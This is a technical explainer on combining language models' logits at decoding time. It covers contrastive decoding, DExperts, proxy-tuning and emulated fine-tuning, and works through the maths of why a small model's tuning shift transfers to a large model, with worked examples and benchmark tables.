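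The sum of the weights acts like an inverse temperature. Temperature is a setting in most text-generation software that divides the logits before softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. When the models agree, weights that sum to 2 have the same effect as a temperature of one half. If the models agree only on the odds of "cat" relative to "dog", weights that sum to 1 preserve those odds, whatever the models predict for other tokens.

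Dekoninck and colleagues build this condition into their method by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights. For example, PreAdd, an earlier method, steers a model away from toxic text with the weights 1 and −0.6, which sum to 0.4. Dividing by the sum turns these into 2.5 and −1.5. Their method requires a positive sum, because a negative one would mean maximising a divergence, which has no useful solution. If the sum is zero, the terms in *P* log *P* cancel, and the best *P* puts all its probability on one token. With the weights 1 and −1, this is the token with the highest ratio of the first model's probability to the second's.

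Adding a small model's tuning shift to a target model uses the weights 1, 1 and −1, which pass the test.

Negative weights work only with products. In the original example, doubling the first model's probabilities and subtracting the second's gives 1.085, −0.175 and 0.090, which is not a distribution. Doing the same with logits gives (3, 0, 0), which softmax turns into 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045. Dog falls from 0.245 to 0.045 because the second model assigns it a higher probability than the first does.

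### Subtracting a small model from a large one

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) uses subtraction to improve a large model's output without any tuning. Language models then tended to repeat themselves when decoding always chose the most likely text, and to drift off topic when it sampled at random. These faults were worse in small models. A token to which the large model assigns a much higher probability than the small one does is therefore likely to reflect something only the large model has learned.

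Contrastive decoding gives each candidate token *x* the score

$$\log p_L(x) - \log p_S(x) \quad\text{if}\quad p_L(x) \ge \alpha \max_{x'} p_L(x'),$$

where $p_L$ and $p_S$ are the large and small models' probabilities after the same prefix. All other tokens score minus infinity. The condition is the plausibility cut-off. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a candidate needs at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's top token.

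Without the cut-off, the method can choose absurd tokens. Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and the small model gives them 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Small model | 0.5 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 0.8 | 10 |

Both models assign the third token a very low probability, but the large model's is ten times the small model's. This is the highest ratio of the three, so the third token is selected. With α at 0.1, the threshold is 0.06, which excludes the third token. The first token has the higher ratio of the remaining two.

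Li and colleagues report that after one prefix, OPT-13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, gave the token *NetMessage* a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio is about 37,500, higher than for any sensible continuation. The ratio can also be too low for an obvious continuation. The word *unicorn* takes two tokens, and after the first, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99. The ratio is almost exactly 1, so worse continuations can have a higher one. The cut-off corrects this too, because the other tokens share a probability of about 0.01 and none can reach a tenth of 0.99.

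The weights here are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so wherever the models agree, every candidate that passes the cut-off gets the same score. For GPT-2, Li and colleagues applied a temperature of 0.5 to the small model, which doubles its logits, so the weights are 1 and −2 and sum to −1. If the two models agree completely, this combination gives the highest score to the least likely token that passes the cut-off. The method therefore depends on the cut-off to keep the text sensible. Removing it lowered the score on MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.92 to 0.01.

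In the main tests, the models generated 256 tokens to follow the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories. The large models included OPT-13B and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, each paired with the smallest model in its family. The program searched for the text with the highest total score, keeping the five best partial texts at each step. The table compares this method's results for OPT-13B with those of greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

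| OPT-13B | MAUVE, news | MAUVE, stories | Coherence, news | Coherence, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Coherence here is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation. Human raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The gain in fluency was less consistent, because raters more often preferred nucleus sampling on stories by GPT-2 XL.

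Part of the advantage came from searching instead of sampling. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrastive scores with GPT-2 XL, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Quality was best when the two models differed most in size, but a small model that only counts three-word sequences was too crude and reduced MAUVE to 0.73. In summarisation, subtracting a small model that was already good at the task gave worse results than using the large model alone.

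Dekoninck and colleagues restrict subtraction in another way. PreAdd subtracts the same model's predictions under a prompt that encourages toxic text, which can affect every token. The formula from Dekoninck and colleagues changes only tokens that this prompt makes more likely. For each token, it starts with the log-probability without the prompt, subtracts 0.96 times the larger of the two log-probabilities, and divides the result by the sum of the weights, 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Tokens that the prompt does not make more likely keep their original relative odds, while a token that it makes 10% more likely loses about nine tenths of its probability relative to them. They tested both formulas on replies to 2,000 toxic forum messages. With Pythia-12b, PreAdd reduced the mean toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183, but raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the original model finds the text, from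 22.9 to 32.4. The restricted version reduced toxicity to 0.170 and left perplexity at 22.9.

### Tests on reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the weights to 1 + β for the large model and −β for the small one. These sum to one for any β. The result is

$$P(x) \propto p_L(x)\left(\frac{p_L(x)}{p_S(x)}\right)^{\beta},$$

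which is the large model's distribution with a correction. In the three-token example, β = 0.5 raises the third token only from 0.001 to 0.003, even without a cut-off, and the first token still leads with 0.65. O'Brien and Lewis kept the cut-off as well.

The large models were untuned models from Meta's first LLaMA family, and the small model had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the program always chose the highest-scoring token.

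| Strength of subtraction | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| β = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

A moderate correction helped at every size, but a strong one lowered the 65B model's score by more than six points. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, the 65B model rose from 84.2% to 88.0%. Other results were mixed. At β = 0.5, accuracy on the harder problems of the MATH set fell from 10.6% to 10.3%, and the smaller models did worse on commonsense questions. Recall of facts on TriviaQA fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. Pure arithmetic fell slightly at every size, so the gain on word problems doesn't come from better calculation. O'Brien and Lewis classified the errors on 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found fewer missing steps and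 misunderstandings but more arithmetic mistakes. This breakdown is weak evidence because the total fell only from 54 errors to 52.

The benefit of subtracting a small model's predictions depends on how much less that model has learned than the large one. Subtracting a fully trained 7B model gave a score of 49.9% on GSM8K, slightly below the large model alone, whereas using a checkpoint of the same 7B model from a tenth of the way through its training gave 57.0%. If the small model has already learned the skill, subtracting its predictions removes part of that skill from the result.

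All these LLaMA models were untuned, and tuned models may benefit less. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) compared several model families and found that the choice of decoding method mattered less after instruction and preference tuning.

### Subtraction as extrapolation

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, explain why the method works when it does. Suppose that a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. Two models from one family give two points on the line, and subtracting the small model's logit extends the line to a larger, hypothetical model. In terms of O'Brien and Lewis's β, the hypothetical model's size is

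$$s_H = s_L\left(\frac{s_L}{s_S}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $s_L$ and $s_S$ are the sizes of the large and small models. For 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, β = 0.5 gives about 430 billion and β = 1 gives about 2.8 trillion. The drop in the 65B model's score at β = 1 would fit an extrapolation that has gone too far.

The two models should come from the same family because the line is meant to show the effect of size alone. If they were trained on different texts, subtraction also reverses the small model's biases. Chang and colleagues describe a small model that mentions Trump less often, relative to Biden, than the large one. Subtracting it pushes the combined prediction towards Trump, even where Biden is the right answer.

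The straight line also fails on easy questions, which Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the answer to a question is *bees*. Both models give that answer a high probability, but only the large one also gives *invertebrates* a substantial probability. The logit for *invertebrates* has risen steeply with size, so the extrapolation places it above *bees*. The cut-off does not reliably prevent this. Suppose the large model gives *bees* 0.5 and *invertebrates* 0.2, and the small model gives them 0.5 and 0.02. Both tokens pass a threshold of 0.05, but the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's is 10 for *invertebrates* and 1 for *bees*, so *invertebrates* wins. It still wins at β = 0.5, with a score of 0.63 against 0.5.

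The proposed remedy is to retrain the small model so that subtracting its predictions gives probabilities extrapolated from several model sizes along a curve that levels off. With this change, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model predicted the answers in two test sets about as well as, or better than, the 12-billion-parameter version.

### Are the gains real?

The strongest criticism of contrastive decoding concerns its use in models that take images as well as text. These models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, and several methods try to prevent this by subtracting the same model's logits for a corrupted input, such as a blurred image, from its logits for the normal one. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes nearly all of the reported improvement to the plausibility cut-off, which removes unlikely tokens and so makes random sampling behave almost like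 greedy decoding.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the subtraction on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, using only those the model had answered "yes". A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no" more strongly than the right ones. The method that adds noise to the image did this for 52% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, barely better than a coin toss. Two other methods reached 64% and 69%, but one of them moved even the wrong answers further towards "yes" on average. In image captioning, replacing the subtraction with random noise of similar size left the scores unchanged or improved them.

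This criticism does not carry over directly to subtracting a small model from a large one. O'Brien and Lewis compared greedy decoding with and without subtraction, and the cut-off can't change a greedy choice because the top token always passes. When they sampled several answers and took a majority vote, the cut-off alone gave no benefit. In the text experiments of Li and colleagues, greedy decoding was far worse than the contrastive method, so a shift towards greedy decoding can't explain the gain. Because of the criticism, though, any test with random sampling needs a comparison that uses the same cut-off without the subtraction.

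Gains from subtraction can also come from sharpening the large model's distribution. If the subtracted model's distribution is nearly flat, the weights 1 + β and −β give a result roughly proportional to $p_L^{1+\beta}$, which is the large model at a lower temperature. This happens even though the weights sum to 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged only when the two models agree. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, deliberately subtract an uncertain distribution. They run a second copy of the same model on a prefix in which placeholders replace the tokens the model was most confident about, and subtract its logits only at steps where the first copy is unsure. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, this improved Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by about 3 to 5% over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Some of that gain could come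 from sharper predictions at difficult steps.

In current model pairs, the correction is usually small. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They found that the two models' log-probabilities for the top-scoring token differed by less than 1 at 81% of positions. With β = 0.5, this multiplies or divides the token's weight by at most 1.65 before rescaling, which changes the chosen token only when another token has a similar weight.

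The second model also takes more time than its size suggests. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that a 1.5B model adds about 3% to the arithmetic of a 65B model. In the measurements by Liu, Dong and colleagues, an 8B Llama model took 6.95 milliseconds per step and its 1B partner added another 3.83, an increase of 55%. Their method recovers much of this time with speculative decoding. A very small model drafts tokens by imitating the large model alone, and the program applies the subtraction only when it checks the drafts. This made generation with 8B models 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average, with the same output distribution as ordinary contrastive decoding.

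## Why can a small model's tuning be added to a large model?

Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model from a large one to strengthen what the large model already does. Adding a second small model, one with extra training, can change what the large model does. For a target model *L*, a small tuned model *S* and a small untuned model *S*₀, the combined logits after a prefix are

$$z_L + (z_S - z_{S_0}).$$

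The bracketed term is the tuning shift, the change that tuning made to the small model's logits. The sum gives the predictions of a tuned large model if tuning would have made the same change to the large model's logits. Three papers developed the formula between 2021 and 2024.

### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used a sum of this kind to keep GPT-2 from writing toxic text. They tuned one GPT-2 model on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had. They called the first model the expert and the second the anti-expert. If these have the logits $z_+$ and $z_-$, the next-token distribution is

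$$\text{softmax}\big(z_L + \alpha(z_+ - z_-)\big) \;\propto\; P_L\left(\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The weight α sets the strength of the shift and was 2.0 in the toxicity tests. The paper's example uses the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model gives *her* a higher probability than *his*, so subtracting its logits makes *her* less likely.

The anti-expert in this method is not the expert's starting point. Both began as the same GPT-2 model, with logits $z_0$, so

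$$z_+ - z_- = (z_+ - z_0) - (z_- - z_0).$$

The program therefore adds one tuning shift and subtracts another. Anything the models learned from both sets of comments, such as the tone of online comments, tends to cancel, which is why Liu and colleagues included the expert. They also tested a version in which the target's own logits replace the expert's. Its weights are 1 + α and −α, as in O'Brien and Lewis's later form of contrastive decoding.

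In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) describe emulated fine-tuning, which applies the change that tuning made to a small model's log-probabilities to a large untuned model. With Meta's Llama 2 models, they add the log-probabilities of the untuned 70B model and the 7B chat model, then subtract those of the untuned 7B model. In one example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model answers with a place but can't identify the right city. The small untuned model gives high probability to his birth year as well as to two cities. Dividing the small chat model's probabilities by the small untuned model's leaves mainly a preference for places over years. The large untuned model has learned the facts but doesn't reliably answer the question. Multiplying its probabilities by this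 ratio favours the correct city.

Proxy-tuning, which Liu and colleagues derived from DExperts in 2024, uses the same formula. They used no strength weight and tuned the small model directly from the one they subtracted. They also pointed out a second way to group the terms:

$$z_S + (z_L - z_{S_0}).$$

The same sum can be written as the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the logits of the large and small untuned models, a contrast like the one in contrastive decoding. Grouped this way, the method adds the benefit of size to a small tuned model, rather than adding tuning to a large one.

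### Tuning as reward maximisation with a penalty

By definition, any tuned model's logits equal the untuned model's logits plus the difference between the two, as Hayase and colleagues note. The result becomes an approximation when the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version is added to a large untuned model's logits. Mitchell and colleagues justify this substitution by describing tuning as a trade-off between earning a reward and staying close to the starting model.

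Suppose a reward *r*(*y*) scores each complete answer *y* to a prompt. The starting model gives the answer probability $P_0(y)$, and tuning looks for the distribution *P* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the best model would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers.

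Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution in a few steps. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

$$\sum_y P(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution from the starting model and the reward,

$$P^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

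$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{P^*(y)}{P_0(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Putting this back into the objective cancels $P_0$ and leaves

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*).$$

As in the proof for the product of models, the best *P* makes the divergence zero and therefore equals $P^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, with sequences of states in place of answers.

The equation for *r*(*y*) shows that the log-ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities acts as a reward. For example, with one-token answers and a β of 1, tuning might change a small model's probabilities for cat, dog and fish from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The ratios are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so the implied rewards are −0.693, 0.405 and 0. The tuned model's average reward is 0.105 and its penalty is also 0.105, so its net reward is zero. The untuned model has no penalty, but its average reward is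 −0.115. A model that always answered dog would have a reward of 0.405 and a penalty of 0.916, so its net reward would be −0.511, lower than that of either model.

Adding 5 to all three rewards would change only *Z*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards lead to the same tuned model if their difference depends only on the prompt. Similarly, adding the same constant to every logit in a list leaves the probabilities unchanged.

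The derivation does not require that anyone used a reward in training. Any tuned model is the best solution for some reward, namely its own log-ratio, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. They then keep the small model's reward and change the starting model. Maximising that reward, with a penalty for leaving the large untuned model, gives

$$P(y) \propto P_L(y)\,\frac{P_S(y)}{P_{S_0}(y)},$$

which is the formula for logit arithmetic, applied to complete answers. Applying it one token at a time is a further approximation.

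Raising the ratio to the power of a strength weight α is the same as dividing β by α, so the weight of 2.0 in the toxicity tests halves the penalty. Rewards can also be mixed. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined their shifts with weights λ and 1 − λ, so a user can adjust the balance between the two without further training.

### The Bayesian reading

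The solution $P^*$ also has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior distribution using evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the untuned model as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so its exponential is that probability. With β at 1, the tuned model generates text as the untuned model would if its offensive texts were left out.

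In the cat, dog and fish example, multiplying the ratios 0.5, 1.5 and 1 by two thirds gives 1/3, 1 and 2/3, which can serve as the probabilities that a judge accepts each answer. If the small untuned model generates the answers, the accepted ones are in the proportions 0.133, 0.4 and 0.133. Dividing these by their total gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which are the small tuned model's probabilities.

Logit arithmetic applies the acceptance probabilities inferred from the small model's tuning to the large model's answers. Suppose the large untuned model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the acceptance probabilities are 1/3, 1 and 2/3. Multiplying them gives 0.167, 0.3 and 0.133, which normalise to 0.278, 0.5 and 0.222. This is a proper Bayesian update as long as acceptance depends only on the answer. If it also depends on which model produced the answer, the small model's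 acceptance probabilities don't apply to the large model.

### When the sum equals a tuned large model

Let *p* be the distribution that the large model would have if someone really tuned it. At a given prefix, let *e* be the small model's tuning shift minus the large model's, token by token. The combined logits are then the truly tuned logits plus *e*, so the combined distribution is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i \exp(e_i)}{\sum_j p_j \exp(e_j)}.$$

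If *e* is the same for every token, it cancels and *q* equals *p*. The exactness condition is therefore that the small and large tuning shifts differ only by a constant at each prefix, though the constant can change from prefix to prefix. In the second grouping, this means that tuning must not change the difference between the large and small models' logits, except by such a constant.

When the condition fails, the size of the error follows from the definition of the KL divergence. Substituting *q* gives

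$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \log \mathbb{E}_p[\exp(e)] - \mathbb{E}_p[e],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average weighted by the truly tuned probabilities. Expanding the logarithm for small *e* leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p(e).$$

The error is therefore about half the variance of the mismatch between the two shifts. The table shows the calculation for the example, assuming that tuning the large model directly would give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

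| | cat | dog | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small untuned | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Small tuned | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Combination | 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
| Large, truly tuned | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Small tuning shift | −0.693 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Large tuning shift | −0.916 | 0.511 | 0.405 |
| Mismatch *e* | 0.223 | −0.105 | −0.405 |

The average of exp(*e*) under *p* is 0.9, whose logarithm is −0.105, and the average of *e* is −0.130. The difference, 0.024 nats (the unit for divergences that use natural logarithms), is the divergence between the combination and the truly tuned large model. Half the variance of *e* is also 0.024. The large untuned model is 0.194 nats from the truly tuned one, so the combination removes about seven eighths of the gap. The small tuned model alone is only 0.030 nats from the truly tuned large model, so the large model contributes little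 in this example.

Multiplying the shift by a strength weight α can correct its size but not its direction. The best α here is about 1.26, and it lowers the error only to 0.017 nats.

The variance rule fails when *e* is large on a rare token. Suppose the mismatch *e* is +12 on a token that should have a probability of 0.00001, and zero on all others. Half the variance is under 0.001, but the true error is 0.97 nats, because the combination gives that token a probability of 62%. A mismatch of −12 on the same token would do almost no harm. As in contrastive decoding, a cut-off can guard against extreme ratios. Mitchell and colleagues take the small tuned model's most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and set the ratio of large to small untuned probabilities to 1 for all the others. DExperts instead discards the target's unlikely tokens before adding the shift, so no shift can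 bring them back.

### What the condition requires of training

The first requirement is to subtract the small model that the tuned model started from. Subtracting a different small model adds the difference between those two models to the shift, although that difference has nothing to do with the tuning. In the example, subtracting a model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 gives combined probabilities of 0.162, 0.730 and 0.108. The error rises from 0.024 to 0.159 nats, nearly as high as the error of the untuned large model.

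Small models often go through several rounds of training, and the one subtracted should be at the stage that corresponds to the large target model's. ThinkLogit, Zhang and colleagues' method for adding long reasoning to a large model, uses R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as its small reasoning model. That model starts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already received extra mathematical training. Subtracting the Math model isolates the reasoning step. Subtracting the general Qwen2.5-1.5B would also include the mathematical training in the shift. Including earlier training can be deliberate. Liu and colleagues subtract the general Llama 2 7B from a code model trained further on general code and then on Python, so their shift covers both stages.

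The second requirement is that tuning has the same effect on the small model as on the large one. Using the same data, reward and penalty for both is a natural way to aim for this. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) offers some support: it finds that the choice of training data generally affects small and large models alike, though not always when the small model is much smaller.

Identical data still doesn't guarantee identical shifts. Much tuning is supervised, which means the model learns to imitate example answers. Korbak and colleagues describe such training as reducing the divergence from the distribution of the examples. If it succeeded completely at both sizes, the small and large tuned models would be identical, and the mismatch *e* would equal the difference between the two *untuned* models' logits. If the examples had probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the small tuned model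 alone would be exactly right, and adding its shift to the large model would introduce an error of 0.023 nats. Real tuning covers few prompts and stops well before this point, so each model keeps much of what it learned before tuning. But the assumption of equal shifts becomes less accurate as supervised tuning overwrites more of the starting model.

### How a small model learns to suit its own limits

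Tuning can shift the two models' logits differently even when both optimise the same reward perfectly. The reward depends on the finished answer, so the shift for a single token depends on what each model is likely to write after it.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues work this out for the token-by-token process. If *s* is the current prefix, *a* the next token and *s′* the prefix with that token appended, then

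$$\beta\log\frac{P^*(a\mid s)}{P_0(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

*V* is the value of a prefix, which measures the reward still to come. When the only reward comes at the end, *r*(*s*, *a*) is zero for every earlier token, so the log-ratio is the change in value. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses this shorter form of the formula and scores partial answers with the ratio.

Working backwards from the end of the text with the equations in *From r to Q* gives the value explicitly:

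$$V(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big],$$

where *R* is the total reward still to come and the average runs over the ways that the *untuned* model might finish the text. If only correct answers are acceptable, so that $e^{R/\beta}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the probability that the untuned model finishes correctly from that point. A small and a large model can have very different probabilities of doing so.

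Suppose a maths problem can be solved by algebra or by trial and error, and the first token of the answer determines the method. Both untuned models use each method half the time.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after choosing algebra | 10% | 90% |
| Correct after choosing trial and error | 40% | 60% |
| Chooses algebra after ideal tuning | 20% | 60% |

The last row is the share of each untuned model's correct answers that use algebra. For the small model this is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. For the large one it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Tuning teaches the small model to avoid algebra, which is right for a model that usually gets algebra wrong. Adding its shift to the large untuned model makes that model choose algebra 20% of the time, whereas its own tuning would have raised the share to 60%. The error at this token is 0.38 nats. If the large untuned model then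 wrote the rest of the answer, it would be right 66% of the time, compared with 75% without the shift.

Before the last token of a text, the small and large models' shifts match if the gap between their values is the same whichever token comes next. This is plausible for a choice of tone, because both models can probably continue politely after a polite opening. It is less plausible when the token commits the model to a calculation, a recalled fact or a long plan. At the last token, the shift depends only on the reward and a constant because no continuation follows, so ideal tuning gives both models matching shifts.

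In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hypothesize the opposite, that reinforcement learning changes output probabilities in ways largely independent of model size. They reason that this training brings out habits the untuned model already has, such as checking a result or backing out of a mistake, and adds little new knowledge. That could make the shifts on words like *wait* or *check* similar across model sizes. But whether a check is worth starting still depends on how well the model can carry it out, and Ouyang and colleagues caution that a large gap in ability may hinder the transfer.

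### The linearity argument in ThinkLogit

In an appendix to the ThinkLogit paper, Zhang and colleagues try to explain why logit arithmetic "behaves approximately linearly across tasks". They assume that the small reasoning model maximises a reward with a KL penalty for leaving its starting model. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned model. Exponentiating the combined logits then gives the product formula above, with the ratio raised to the power α. They conclude that the linearity follows from the form of the optimum and from logits being log-probabilities.

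The main small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained to imitate reasoning texts from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, not to maximise a reward as the opening assumption requires. The assumption holds only in the weak sense that every tuned model is optimal when its own log-ratio is taken as the reward. The expression for the reward also omits the term β log *Z*, but this is harmless because the term depends only on the prompt.

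The final equation is correct as algebra for next-token probabilities, but it would hold for any three models with a shared vocabulary. It would still hold if the reasoning model were replaced with one tuned to write recipes, or if the subtracted model came from a different developer, because the exponential of the sum would still be the product of the powers. The equation therefore can't explain why the method should work for some models and tasks and not for others. The argument also introduces the reward for a whole answer, *y*, but applies the result to next-token logits without accounting for the values of unfinished texts.

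For complete answers, the argument shows that the combination is the best solution to the problem of maximising the small model's implicit reward while staying close to the large untuned model. Tuning the large model would give the same solution only if the large model's shift equals α times the small model's shift, plus a constant. The appendix doesn't state this premise. With α = 1, the maths problem above satisfies every assumption the appendix states, but the combination still favours the wrong method.

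Zhang and colleagues address the mismatch elsewhere in the paper with a variant called ThinkLogit-DPO. They train the small model further on pairs of answers, some in which the large model was right and the small one wrong, and some the other way round. This adapts the small model's shift to the large model's strengths and errors, which would be unnecessary if the original shift already suited the large model.

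One can test the missing premise by tuning both sizes in the same way and comparing their shifts. Ouyang and colleagues do this for several sizes of Qwen2.5 using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They find that transfer improves as the similarity rises, but cosine similarity is only a rough guide to the error. Adding 5 to every entry of the small shift (−0.693, 0.405, 0) changes no probability, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new lists is −0.12 instead of 1. Cosine similarity also counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including the many that the tuned model would almost never choose. The variance of *e* under the tuned large model's probabilities ignores constants and gives likely tokens more weight, so it tracks the error more closely, provided no rare token has a large positive mismatch.

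## How well does the transfer work, and what do differences in training do to it?

Logit arithmetic reproduces a tuned large model exactly only if tuning shifts the logits of the small and large models in the same way. Real models never quite meet this condition, so the method has to be judged by how much of the benefit of tuning carries over. To be useful, the combination has to beat both the large untuned model and the small tuned one, which takes much less compute to run alone. Many published results give only the improvement over the untuned model, which is easier to beat because untuned models' output often doesn't address the question at all.

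### Chat tuning in Llama and Falcon

The first tests, in 2023 and early 2024, used model families in which the small and large models had been tuned similarly. Mitchell and colleagues tested Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, whose largest model has 180 billion parameters. The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated whether a critical user would be satisfied.

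On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, adding the small model's tuning shift to the large untuned model gave nearly 0.7 for factuality and a smaller gain in helpfulness. Adding the large model's shift to the small untuned model mostly improved helpfulness. This suggests that knowledge depends mainly on the size of the model that is pretrained, and helpfulness on the size of the model that is tuned.

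GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of facts. It agreed with human annotators about whether an answer contained any error on only 61 of 100 answers. Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them.

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on existing benchmarks, using the difference in logits between Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The table gives percentages for four of their five tests.

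| Model | Open-ended instructions | Grade-school maths | Misleading questions, multiple choice | Misleading questions, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B untuned | 2.1 | 6.6 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B plus shift | 83.4 | 26.4 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B plus shift | 88.0 | 32.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
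| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

In the fifth test, the untuned models continued hateful statements with toxic text about 70% of the time, and the shift reduced this to almost zero. Averaged over the five tests, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and chat models at 13B and 88% at 70B.

The same calculation for the 7B chat model alone gives about 87% and 76%, so most of the gap closes without the large model. Adding the large model closes a few more percentage points at 13B and about 12 more at 70B.

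Proxy-tuning was also weaker in maths than the average suggests. The 70B model with the shift solved 32.0% of the problems, against 51.8% for the 70B chat model, so proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap between the base and chat models. On misleading open-ended questions, it did better than direct tuning. At 70B, 92.3% of its answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, although slightly fewer were informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact.

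The maths answers fit this pattern, with the small model mainly influencing how the large one approached a problem. The shift raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of an equation, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 on the right-hand side, where it writes the result.

Liu and colleagues also tuned all three sizes of Llama 2 themselves on the same two sets of examples, which comes closer to the conditions the theory assumes. One set contained trivia questions and the other contained maths problems with worked solutions.

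| Model | Trivia | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| 7B tuned | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 13B plus shift | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B tuned | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B plus shift | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B tuned | 63.1 | 67.9 |

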